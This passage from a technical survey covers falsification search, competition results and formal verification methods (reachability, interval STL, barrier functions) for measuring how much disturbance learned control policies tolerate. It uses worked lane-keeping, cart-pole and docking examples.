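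The lane-keeping robot shows that the choice between them can matter. It starts in the middle of its lane and must stay within 1 of the centre for 10 steps. In the third column of the table, each push is drawn uniformly at random from −0.1 to 0.1. In the fourth, an adversary chooses the worst pushes from the same range.

| Policy | Robustness without pushes | Mean robustness, random pushes | Robustness, worst pushes | Tolerance |
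|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 1 |
| u = 0.3 − x | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| u = −0.05x | 1 | about 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Without pushes, u = −x and u = −0.05x get the same score. With random pushes, u = −x has the higher average score, so a learner that is free to choose any policy would now find the best one. But because random pushes mostly cancel out, the average still ranks u = −0.05x above u = 0.3 − x, even though u = 0.3 − x tolerates almost six times as much disturbance. Only the worst-case score ranks all three policies by their tolerance.

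Adversarial training aims for a policy that keeps a positive robustness value under every disturbance up to a set size. In practice, the adversary tries only some of these disturbances and may miss the harmful ones, so a policy that keeps a positive value in all the disturbances tried may still have a tolerance below that size.

Algorithms designed for robustness had mixed results in the 2022 tests by Glossop and colleagues and the 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, both of which measured reward instead of STL robustness. The reward-machine, tube, time-robustness and F-16 experiments included no policies trained adversarially or in a randomised simulator, so they do not show whether an STL reward or disturbances in training would widen the margin more. In the first three, the evidence for robustness-based rewards comes only from runs without added disturbances.

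## How can the smallest disturbance that breaks a policy be found?

A team that can only run its policy in a simulator cannot calculate the closed-loop gain, and random tests rarely find the most harmful disturbance. The team can instead search for it using falsification, which looks for a run that violates the specification and uses the robustness value as a guide. A run that scores 0.05 is closer to failure than one that scores 0.4, so the search next tries disturbances similar to the one that produced the 0.05.

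### How falsification works

The search needs a simulator, an STL formula and a list of things it may vary, such as the starting state and the wind. Because no computer can choose the wind separately for every instant, the team describes it with a few numbers, for example one constant value for every five seconds. If z stands for all these numbers and x_z for the run they produce, the task is to

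minimise ρ(φ, x_z) over all allowed z, and stop when the value turns negative.

Each attempt takes one simulation. The optimiser needs only z and the resulting score, so the policy and the machine can both be black boxes. A common choice is CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, simulates each one, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest scores. Two widely used tools, Breach for Matlab models and PSY-TaLiRo for Python, compute the robustness values and run the optimiser.

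The earlier black-box lane-keeping policy, which corrects deviations up to 0.1 and doubles larger ones, shows why the guidance helps. Suppose the search can choose ten pushes between −0.06 and 0.06. Independent random pushes almost never break the policy, because breaking it takes several pushes in a row near the same limit. But each change that better aligns the pushes slightly increases the largest deviation and lowers the robustness, say from 0.95 to 0.92. An optimiser that keeps lowering the robustness this way soon reaches a deviation above 0.1, and the robot leaves the lane.

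Searching for the smallest disturbance that breaks a policy is a less demanding use of robustness than measuring a safety margin, because only the sign of the robustness determines whether a run is a violation. A badly scaled predicate therefore cannot cause a false alarm, though it can still slow the search.

### Tolerance as a set of parameter changes

Ordinary falsification searches a fixed range of disturbances for any failure. Measuring a safety margin requires finding the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues formulated this as a search problem for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

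They collect the properties of the system that may change in a list of numbers δ, with nominal values δ₀. The tolerance of a policy is the largest set Δ such that, for every δ in Δ, every run of the closed loop has a robustness of at least zero. For CarRun, the simulated car described earlier, δ consists of the steering and speed factors, with nominal values of 20 and 0.5, so the tolerance is a region of the plane around (20, 0.5). The distance from that point to the nearest failure gives the disturbance tolerance as a single number.

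Zhang and colleagues do not try to compute the region. Even for a single δ, they would have to show that a random system with a neural network in it has no violating run at all. The region can also have any shape, including holes and separate pieces, so a policy might fail with 10% more mass and work with 20% more. They look instead for the nearest failure:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(δ) < 0

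Here Γ(δ) is the lowest robustness of any run with the parameters δ. Finding some failure is usually easy. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of a cart-pole controller that works when each push has a force of 10 N but drops the pole at 20 N. A designer learns little from a failure that occurs when the force is doubled. Small changes are more likely to occur in practice, and a designer who wants to improve the policy would start with them.

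### A search inside a search

The method has an outer search over parameter changes and an inner search over runs.

1. The outer search proposes a batch of parameter changes, for example "steering factor 17, speed factor 0.4".
2. For each of them, the program sets up a simulator with these parameters.
3. The inner search looks for the worst run in this simulator by varying the starting state or the inputs. It continues after the first violation, because the depth of the worst violation helps the outer search.
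4. The outer search scores each parameter change by its distance from δ₀ and its worst robustness, then proposes a new batch.

An ordinary falsification tool could instead search over all the unknowns at once and minimise the sum of robustness and distance, but it may miss the smallest change that breaks the policy because a larger change can have a lower sum. Suppose a change at distance 0.1 has a worst robustness of −0.01, and one at distance 0.3 has −0.5. Both break the policy, but the sums are 0.09 and −0.2, so the tool selects the larger change. Zhang and colleagues observed this in their one-layer searches, which tended to miss small changes that barely violate the rule.

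Separating the layers does not help when the worst-case robustness is nearly the same in every direction. In CarRun, the outer search might compare these two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (16.566, 0.409) | (15.136, 0.447) |
| Normalised distance from nominal | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| Worst-case robustness | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Similarity to the nominal worst run | 0.900 | 0.995 |

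Judged by robustness, B is very slightly closer to failure. The last row contains the additional guide that Zhang and colleagues propose. They write the worst run under the changed parameters and the worst run under the nominal ones as two long lists of numbers, T and T₀, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = T · T₀ / (‖T‖ ‖T₀‖)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The idea is that a policy overfits to the simulator it learned in, so a run that looks unlike the nominal one may be a sign that the policy is losing control. By this measure A is more promising, and the difference between 0.900 and 0.995 is much clearer than the one between 0.130 and 0.125.

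The example explains the idea but does not test it, since it includes no failure further out in A's direction. The cosine also ignores length, so if every number in the run doubled, the similarity would still be 1, even if the car were twice as far from the centre of the road.

### Six learned policies

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems with learned policies. They ran each search three times, with 10,000 simulations for a one-layer search and 100 outer × 100 inner simulations for a two-layer search. The table gives the smallest violating change that each method found in its three runs. The distances are normalised so that parameters with different units can be combined.

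| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle (car on a circular track) | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The one-layer tool could not represent the parameters of the cruise control system. In the other five systems, the two-layer search found a smaller violating change than the one-layer tool did. For CarCircle, someone relying on the one-layer result would have believed the policy tolerates twice as much change as it does.

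With the similarity measure added, the search found smaller changes in four of the six systems and larger ones in cruise control and the water tank. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. In the 2023 version, three runs of the same two-layer search on the learned water-tank controller found their nearest violations at 0.43, 0.34 and 0.30, a much wider spread than the gap between 0.296 and 0.319. The improvement for CarCircle is more convincing, because the three earlier runs on that system reached only 0.16, 0.10 and 0.16.

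The similarity measure also increased the number of violations found in five systems, for instance from 22 to 57 for CarCircle. But finding more violations does not mean a better estimate of the tolerance. In the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 violations and the plain two-layer search found 54, yet the nearest violation found by the one-layer search was slightly further away.

### Learned and classical controllers

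The 2023 experiments also included controllers designed by classical methods, which allows a rough comparison. Each entry is the smallest parameter change found to cause a violation in any of six searches. Three searches sampled changes at random, and three used CMA-ES.

| System | Classical controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | 0.03 | 0.03 |
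| Adaptive cruise control | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Fuel control | none found | none found |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from maps of the parameter space that the classical controllers had larger safe regions, for example in cart-pole, lunar lander and cruise control. The nearest violations support this for cart-pole and cruise control, but in the water tank the learned controller did much better. The experiment used only one trained controller per system, so it cannot establish which kind generally tolerates larger disturbances.

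How robustness changes as disturbances grow matters more for its use as a margin. The maps divide the parameter space into 400 cells, with an inner search run in each. As the parameters moved away from their nominal values, worst-case robustness often declined smoothly for classical controllers but changed more abruptly for learned ones. In cruise control, it dropped suddenly when the maximum acceleration of the car in front reached about 0.17, and in the water tank it jumped from positive to negative near an inflow rate of 0.1. It also drops suddenly for the black-box lane-keeping policy, which is why extrapolating from small disturbances overestimated that policy's tolerance tenfold.

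Cliffs also make the search harder. The classical cart-pole controller had a flat region of high robustness with a steep edge, so CMA-ES had no slope to follow within that region. Random sampling found the nearest violation, at 0.38, while the best CMA-ES run found one at 0.42.

### What a failed search leaves open

If the CarCircle policy fails at a distance of 0.068, its tolerance is at most 0.068, even if the search missed smaller disturbances that also break it. Anyone with the simulator can verify the failure by replaying the run. This bound applies to the simulated car, and the real one may fail at a smaller or larger distance.

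Failing to find a violation does not set a lower limit on the size of disturbance that breaks a policy. In the two-layer method, the inner search has only 100 simulations to find the worst run for each parameter change. If it misses a violation, the outer search treats that change as safe, which Zhang and colleagues name as a threat to their results. Such errors can only make the reported distance too large.

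Results for the fuel-control system depend heavily on the test setup. None of the searches broke either of its controllers, and Zhang and colleagues describe the system as always robust within the range of sensor errors given by Toyota, which published the model. But in an annual competition for falsification tools, random testing broke a requirement on the same model in all ten trials, after an average of 25 simulations. The competition varied the throttle and engine speed instead of the sensor errors and set its own limit on the air-fuel ratio.

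The competition provides the best evidence on failed searches, because many tools are tested on the same systems. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each, and the organisers replay the reported violations where their software allows it. Some violations reported by one tool, FalCAuN, did not recur in the replays, because it evaluates the formula at discrete moments and ignores the signal in between.

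One benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called FReaK found a violation in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average, and lists no violation from the other tools that tried. FReaK learns a simple model of the closed loop from its simulations, calculates the least robust run of that model and tries it on the real simulator. FReaK did not take part the next year, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists no violation for the condenser, so the controller could look safe to someone who read only the newer results.

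A second neural controller moves a levitating magnet to a reference position and must settle close to it within a set time. Three of the 2026 tools used very different methods:

| Tool | Method | Trials with a violation | Trials with a violation when the magnet may be slightly further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSee | tree search over the parts of the formula | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GLLMPro | a language model, GPT-5, proposes the inputs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
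| PSY-TaLiRo | statistical model of the robustness values | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the stricter requirement, PSY-TaLiRo needed the fewest simulations of the three tools, 76 on average. When the requirement was relaxed slightly, it found no violation, while GLLMPro needed only 170 simulations to find one. So a violation may still exist when a tool finds none, even if that tool succeeded on a similar requirement. Neither neural controller is described as trained with reinforcement learning, but the same problem applies to any black box.

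When a search finds no violation, some tools can still estimate how much of the search space contains violations. Part-X, an optimiser within PSY-TaLiRo, does this. For the ground-collision avoidance system of a simulated F-16 with a conventional controller, it found no violation and gave a 95% confidence interval from zero to zero for that share. The search space consisted of only three starting angles. However, another optimiser in the same toolbox found a crash in all ten trials, after 123 simulations on average. The estimated share can round to zero even when failures exist, and it also depends on how well Part-X models the robustness between its samples. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these intervals in depth.

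In at least one competition benchmark, the synthetic neural model SB2, no tool found a failure in 2025 or 2026. The model may never fail, or its failures may be rare and hard to reach. Only a proof that covers all runs could show that it never fails.

### Which parameters may change, and how far apart they are

Even with a perfect search, the smallest violating distance depends on which parameters are allowed to vary. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues offers four parameters for cart-pole: the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, and the force of each push. For the lunar lander, it offers wind, turbulence and gravity. A search that varies only two of these parameters cannot find a policy's weakness to a third. Adding a parameter can only reduce the smallest violating distance or leave it unchanged, because every earlier change remains available. A published tolerance of 0.3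 over two parameters may therefore be a weaker result than 0.2 over four.

The parameters also need a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide which failure counts as the smallest. In raw units, CarRun candidate A is 3.4 away from the nominal values and B is 4.9 away, and both distances come almost entirely from the first factor, whose numbers are larger. After normalisation, B is nearer, at 0.184 against 0.190 for A. These figures are consistent with dividing the first factor by about 30 and the second by about 0.6. If the engineer considered a range of 1.2 more realistic for the second factor, the distances would become about 0.14 for A and 0.17 for B, and A would again be nearer.

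For the same reason, distances in different systems are not comparable. The distances of 0.020 for the lunar lander and 0.256 for cart-pole do not show that the cart-pole policy is thirteen times as tolerant, because normalising by a wide wind range gives every realistic gust a small distance. A useful report would give the violating parameters in physical units along with the normalised distance.

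The measured size of a disturbance also depends on how changes in several parameters are combined. Zhang and colleagues use the straight-line distance, which counts two simultaneous changes of 0.1 as 0.14. Taking the larger of the two would give 0.1. Neither formula accounts for some combinations being more likely than others. For example, a heavily loaded car may also respond more slowly to its brakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could instead measure distances between the resulting dynamics.

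Their strict definition is also a problem when the system is random, because a single violation in a million runs under nominal conditions means the policy has no tolerance at all. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests policies on a fixed grid of changes instead of searching, with mass and friction each at 75%, 100% and 125% of nominal and 10,000 episodes per combination. With nominal mass and friction, a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation to drive a simulated car exceeded its safety budget in 19.9% of episodes. At nominal mass, the rate rose from 18.3% with low friction to 21.6% with high friction. The smallest disturbance that breaks this policy is zero, so the failure rate is more informative. A grid measures this rate well at the chosen points, but it can miss a failure between them.

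### Retraining on the failures

Designers can use the violations they find to train the policy. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) proposes replacing the learned adversary of ordinary adversarial training with falsification. A falsification tool can work directly from a formal requirement, so it does not need the carefully designed reward that a learned adversary does.

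Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, apply the idea to a simulated ship that must reach a goal and obey international collision-avoidance rules. In STL, the rules have the form "if an encounter of this type persists, then turn clearly within a set time and remove the risk of collision". The disturbance is the behaviour of a second ship, which must also follow the rules, so that any violation can be attributed to the policy.

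Violations of rules of this form are hard to find because most random scenarios satisfy the rule without any encounter taking place, just as a car satisfies the braking rule if the driver never brakes. Müller and colleagues therefore compute separate robustness values for the encounter and the manoeuvre, so that the search first brings the ships into an encounter and then looks for a wrong manoeuvre. They also divide distances by the maximum speed and angles by the maximum turning rate, which expresses these margins in seconds and keeps one quantity from masking another.

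Training alternates with falsification. In each round, the program creates 16 new scenarios and runs up to 320 simulations on each to try to make the current policy fail. These scenarios replace the oldest ones in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on random draws from the pool. The table compares a policy trained on random scenarios with three policies trained this way, each with a different optimiser. All were tested on 10,000 random scenarios, and the figures are averages over ten training runs.

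| | Random training | Training on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Scenarios in which the rules apply | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Obeys the rules when they apply | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| No violation, all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |

When the rules applied, the retrained policies broke them about half as often. But these policies also got into more encounters, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to 3.4–3.7%. The ships also reached their goal much less often. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the random scenarios and reused them for the other scenarios, so better settings might make this drop smaller.

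The gain was much larger in scenarios produced by falsification. The policy with random training obeyed the rules in 35.9% of the cases where they applied, and the retrained policies did so in 72–73%. The retrained policies still failed in more than a quarter of these cases, even though the test favoured them by using scenarios from the pools on which they had trained.

Müller and colleagues did not measure, before or after retraining, how far the second ship must depart from ordinary behaviour to make the policy fail. It is therefore unclear whether retraining increased the size of the smallest harmful disturbance or only taught the policy to handle more of the larger ones. Running the two-layer search on the original and retrained policies, with the same parameters and scales, would give an upper limit on the smallest disturbance that breaks each one. A larger limit after retraining would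 be encouraging, but it could also mean that the remaining failures had become harder to find.

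## Can a margin be proved when the policy is a neural network?

Unlike a search that finds no violation, a proof can set a lower limit on a policy's disturbance tolerance because it covers every disturbance in a stated set, including those nobody tried. Whether a proof is possible depends on what the team knows about the policy.

People call a policy a black box in two situations. In the first, the team has the network's weights but cannot tell by reading them how the machine will behave. A program can still analyze the weights, because a network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations and the program can bound the result of each one. In the second, the team does not have the weights, perhaps because a supplier delivered the policy as a sealed component, or the team cannot read the policy's internal memory, so it can only run the policy and observe what it does.

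Most of the methods below need the network's weights and the machine's equations. Without them, the team can use falsification, statistical bounds from sampled runs, or a sampling method that assumes a limit on how fast robustness can change. Manganaris and colleagues also describe methods that learn an approximate boundary of the safe states without an explicit model. The learned boundary is another trained network, and someone would have to bound its errors before it counted as a proof.

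### Enclosing every run

Reachability analysis computes all the states that the closed loop can be in at each step. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) defines these reachable sets by a recursion, in which f is one step of the closed loop under the policy π:

Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ; π), starting from R₀, the set of possible starting states

The exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the program computes larger sets that contain them. If every state in the larger sets is safe, so is every state the machine can reach. If some are unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never reach those states.

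With boxes as sets and a bounded disturbance, the method works as follows.

1. Enclose the possible starting states in a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
2. Push the box through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the policy's action.
3. Put the limits on state, action and disturbance into the machine's equations to get a box for the next state.
4. Repeat until the boxes cover the whole period to which the formula refers.
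5. Evaluate the STL formula on the sequence of boxes.

*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) supplies the last step by giving each predicate an interval of scores instead of one number. It then takes the usual minima and maxima of the lower ends and upper ends separately. Suppose the corridor robot's distance d from the wall lies between 0.7 and 0.9 m at one step and between 0.75 and 1.0 m at the next. The predicate d ≥ 0.8 then scores [−0.1, 0.1] at the first step and [−0.05, 0.2] at the second. Over the two steps, "always" gives [−0.1, 0.1] and "eventually" gives [−0.05, 0.2].

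Baird and colleagues prove that the robustness of every run inside the boxes lies in the resulting interval, so the interval's lower end is a guaranteed minimum for all disturbances in the set. If the lower end is negative and the upper end positive, as in both examples, the method cannot determine whether the runs satisfy the specification.

For "eventually", the lower end is positive only if a whole box lies inside the target at a single step. This rules out a case that the envelope argument of Das and colleagues leaves open, in which a disturbed run misses the target at every step. However, the verdict stays undecided when all runs reach the target but at different times.

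Other methods evaluate formulas on sets other than boxes. For linear systems, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) converts the formula into a related logic whose predicates refer to whole reachable sets.

### A network with one unit

The lane-keeping robot, which starts at 0, moves by u + d at each step and must keep |x| ≤ 1, shows how the boxes grow. Its policy is now a network with a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

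u = 0.25 − max(0, 0.5x + 0.25)

For x ≥ −0.5, this equals −0.5x, which is the earlier policy with a = 0.5. For x < −0.5, the unit outputs zero, so the correction stays at 0.25 however far left the robot drifts.

Let each push lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At x = 0 the policy does nothing, so after one step x is in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic then gives for the second step:

- The input of the unit, 0.5x + 0.25, is in [0.2, 0.3].
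- This is positive, so the unit passes it on unchanged.
- The action u is in [−0.05, 0.05].
- The next position, x + u + d, is in [−0.25, 0.25].

The true range is only [−0.15, 0.15]. The calculation treats x and u as unrelated, so it includes the case where a robot at 0.1 steers a further 0.05 to the right, although the policy always steers left from there. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) finds the same weakness in earlier methods, which assumed that the network could output its extreme values at every state.

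| Step | True range of x | Range by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.175 to 0.175 | −0.475 to 0.475 |
| 4 | −0.188 to 0.188 | −0.813 to 0.813 |
| 5 | −0.194 to 0.194 | −1.319 to 1.163 |

The method guarantees a robustness of at least 0.525 over three steps, where the true worst case is 0.825. It guarantees nothing over five steps, although the robot never gets further than 0.2 from the centre.

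The program bounds the tolerance by repeating the calculation with larger and larger pushes and keeping the largest size for which the lower end of the robustness interval is not negative. This bound is 0.21 for three steps, where the true tolerance is 0.5, and 0.009 for ten steps, where the true tolerance is 0.31.

Such a bound underestimates the margin but is safe. The set of pushes up to 0.21 includes all smaller pushes, so they need no separate check. The method also cannot miss a sudden drop in robustness. For example, if a program had access to the rule inside the black-box policy that doubles deviations beyond 0.1, the boxes would extend past 0.1 at a push size of 0.06, and the program would then include the doubling in its calculation.

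### Tighter enclosures

One remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. It encloses each operation between two linear functions of its inputs and combines these into linear bounds for the whole calculation. In the example, the unit is active whenever x ≥ −0.5, so the verifier finds u = −0.5x and x + u = 0.5x, and the ranges are exact. Errors arise only when a unit's input can be either positive or negative, because the unit's graph then has a bend, which straight lines can enclose only loosely.

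The program can also split a box and treat the parts separately. Splitting [−0.1, 0.1] at zero reduces the interval range after the second step from ±0.25 to ±0.2. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. But halving the range of each of 12 state variables gives 4,096 boxes, and halving each range again gives almost 17 million.

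Boxes cause another error when there are several state variables. If the possible states form a square turned by 45°, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the next step starts from that larger box. Manganaris and colleagues report that this wrapping effect made errors compound rapidly in early tools. Newer tools use more flexible shapes or polynomial approximations.

A program can write the whole run as one formula instead of enclosing the states at every step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two approaches. The single formula contains a copy of the network for each step, which can make it intractable. Enclosing a few steps at a time is often more practical, but the errors in each enclosure carry over to the next.

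Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hashemi and others that extends the single-formula idea to general STL. It builds a network that takes the starting state as input and outputs the robustness of the resulting run. This is possible because ReLU units can compute minima and maxima exactly; for example, max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Ordinary network verification then checks whether the output can be negative. In principle, the disturbances at each step can also be inputs, and the smallest possible output is then the worst-case robustness over the disturbance set.

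### Lipschitz bounds

A method that needs less computation uses a Lipschitz constant for the network, which limits how fast its action can change with the state. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the sizes of the weights, layer by layer. In the one-unit network this gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The robot's deviation can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step, plus the new push. Interval arithmetic gave the same growth, because a Lipschitz constant, as in Akella and Ames's bound, limits only the size of a change, not its direction.

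A single constant for the policy and machine together gives a better bound. In the example, x + u rises with x at a rate of either 0.5 or 1, so the constant is 1, and each step's push of size ε adds at most ε to the deviation. The guaranteed tolerance is 0.33 over three steps and 0.1 over ten.

A second method by Hashemi and others applies the same idea to the robustness value itself and does not need the network's weights. It simulates runs from many starting states and estimates how fast robustness changes between them. Suppose robustness changes at most five times as fast as the starting state, and every possible starting state is within 0.01 of a simulated one. If every simulated run has robustness above 0.05, the runs from all other starting states also satisfy the formula.

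This is a proof only if the limit of five is known to be correct. An estimate from samples can miss a sharp drop between them. Disturbances also greatly increase the number of runs needed. A grid with 20 values for each of ten successive pushes would need about ten trillion simulations.

### Functions that certify safety

Another way to avoid accumulating errors is to prove a property of a single step that applies at every step. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state. This number must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If B is at most zero now, it must also be at most zero after one step, for every disturbance in the set. Together, these conditions ensure that no run can reach an unsafe state.

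For the one-unit policy, B(x) = |x| − 0.5 works for pushes up to 0.25. If |x| ≤ 0.5, the next position is 0.5x + d, whose size is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. So the robot stays within 0.5 of the centre forever, with a robustness of at least 0.5. No larger bound on the pushes guarantees safety forever, because a steady leftward push of more than 0.25 eventually takes the robot past −0.5, where the fixed correction is too weak to stop it.

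A Lyapunov function V certifies that the machine settles at a resting point. V is zero at that point and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step. The basic form assumes no disturbance.

People usually cannot guess such a function for a realistic machine, so they train a second network to serve as one. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that the trained network may still violate them at other states. A verifier must therefore check the conditions over the whole region. If it finds a violation, the designers can add that state to the training data and try again.

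Li and colleagues show how the verifier α,β-CROWN certifies that an inequality holds everywhere in a box of states. For a Lyapunov function V, it computes a linear lower bound on the decrease, V(x) − V(next x), over the box. The minimum of this bound is easy to find because a linear function is smallest at a corner. If the minimum is positive, V decreases throughout the box; otherwise the program splits the box and repeats. Near the resting point V can hardly decrease any further, so the check there needs a small numerical tolerance. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) also builds on this verifier.

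The table compares the tolerances that these methods guarantee for the one-unit policy.

| Method | Tolerance over 3 steps | Tolerance over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Lipschitz constant of the network alone | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Lipschitz constant of the closed loop | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Linear bounds, while the unit stays active | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Barrier function | 0.25 | 0.25 |
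| True value | 0.50 | 0.31 |

A barrier function suits "always" requirements, particularly those with no time limit. Manganaris and colleagues note that certificates normally show only that a system stays in a region or converges to a point or path, although time-varying barrier functions can handle some other STL formulas. Reachable sets are the more general tool for deadlines and nested operators.

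### What current tools can prove

Verifying a neural network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. A yearly competition measures what is feasible in practice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed loops with neural controllers, which had at most five hidden layers and a thousand units. In the table, the number of control steps is the number of times the network chose an action during the period the proof covers.

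| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 units | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 units | 30 | two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 units | 30 | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
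| Quadrotor holding an altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 units | 50 | two tools proved it, in 33 and 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 units | 40 | no tool proved it |

The requirements can all be written in STL, but they are simple, such as staying out of a region or reaching one by a deadline. The tools reported "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", but not a guaranteed robustness value or the largest disturbance the system could tolerate. Most benchmarks vary only the starting state. One of the few with a disturbance, a simple car model, adds an error of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration. The results show which closed loops the tools can enclose, but a team that wanted to find the largest tolerated disturbance would have to repeat the calculation for larger disturbances.

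Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and obstacle controllers as products of reinforcement learning. The robust version of the obstacle controller was trained on whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points. The tool CORA then needed 2.3 seconds instead of 412 to verify it, and a second tool could split the starting states into 25 boxes instead of 640. This is good evidence that robust training makes proofs easier. It does not show that robust training lets the controller tolerate larger disturbances, because both versions met the same requirement and nobody measured how much disturbance each could take.

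The competition's most relevant failure involves the docking controller, which must keep a craft's speed below a limit that falls as the craft approaches its target. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys this rule, but no tool has proved it, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the limit's nonlinear form. The starting states probably contribute too, because in the least favourable corner of the starting box the craft is only about 0.007 m/s below the limit, so a slightly loose enclosure is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach, one of the tools, succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, which raises this initial margin to about 0.2 m/s.

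Robustness is therefore useful in verification, because it determines how much error an enclosure can have before the proof fails. A policy whose worst run has a robustness of 0.2 can be verified with a much looser enclosure than one whose worst run has 0.007.

Frequent control steps also make a proof harder. A cart-pole controller with a control step of 0.02 seconds had to settle the pole by second 8 and hold it until second 10, so the proof had to cover about 500 passes through the network. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only for a starting box 40% as wide in each direction as the original. From 2025 to 2026, the set of solved problems hardly changed, and the main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

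### Policies with memory

All the controllers in the competition choose their action from the current inputs alone. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as a memory. Policies often need this memory when the sensors do not measure something relevant, such as a steady wind.

Suppose a lane-keeping policy stores the sum m of all past positions and steers by u = −0.5x − 0.1m. Two robots are both at x = 0, but the first has m = 0 and the second, which has been to the right of the centre, has m = 2. Without any push, the first stays at 0 and the second moves to −0.2, even though the distance between their physical states was zero.

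The robustness value of a finished run depends only on physical signals, so it can be computed without a recurrent policy's hidden state. A proof about future behaviour must cover the physical state x and the hidden state together, because the next action depends on both. A box around x alone does not bound that action, and a barrier function of x alone cannot work in general. The incremental stability condition of D'Amico and colleagues must also include the hidden state. Hidden units have no physical scale, so any distance that combines them with lengths in metres is partly arbitrary.

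*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the hidden state as part of the reachable sets. The sets keep an exact on/off choice for every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative. In the main example, a recurrent network with 8 units controls two carts connected by springs and dampers, and another with 4 units models the carts. By step 5, at 0.1 seconds per step, the sets have accumulated nine such ReLU units, allowing up to 512 on/off combinations. To limit this growth, the method can treat only the most important units exactly and enclose the rest in triangles, which gives larger sets.

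The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find the starting states that lead there. It is more exact than earlier methods, but the example covers only half a second and includes no disturbance. The example also assumes that the policy's memory starts at zero, so a proof of this kind would not cover a policy that takes over with its memory already filled.

Such proofs still do not work for larger recurrent policies. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an older approach that replaces the network with a finite state machine, which becomes exponentially harder to build as the hidden state grows. Another approach computes reachable sets but needs fully known, deterministic dynamics. The paper concludes that existing methods cannot effectively verify recurrent policies from reinforcement learning,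 and it offers probabilistic guarantees instead. *pacSTL* (2025) also gives probabilistic guarantees for STL. It evaluates interval robustness on reachable sets computed from data, and its bounds hold with a chosen probability.

### A proof about a model

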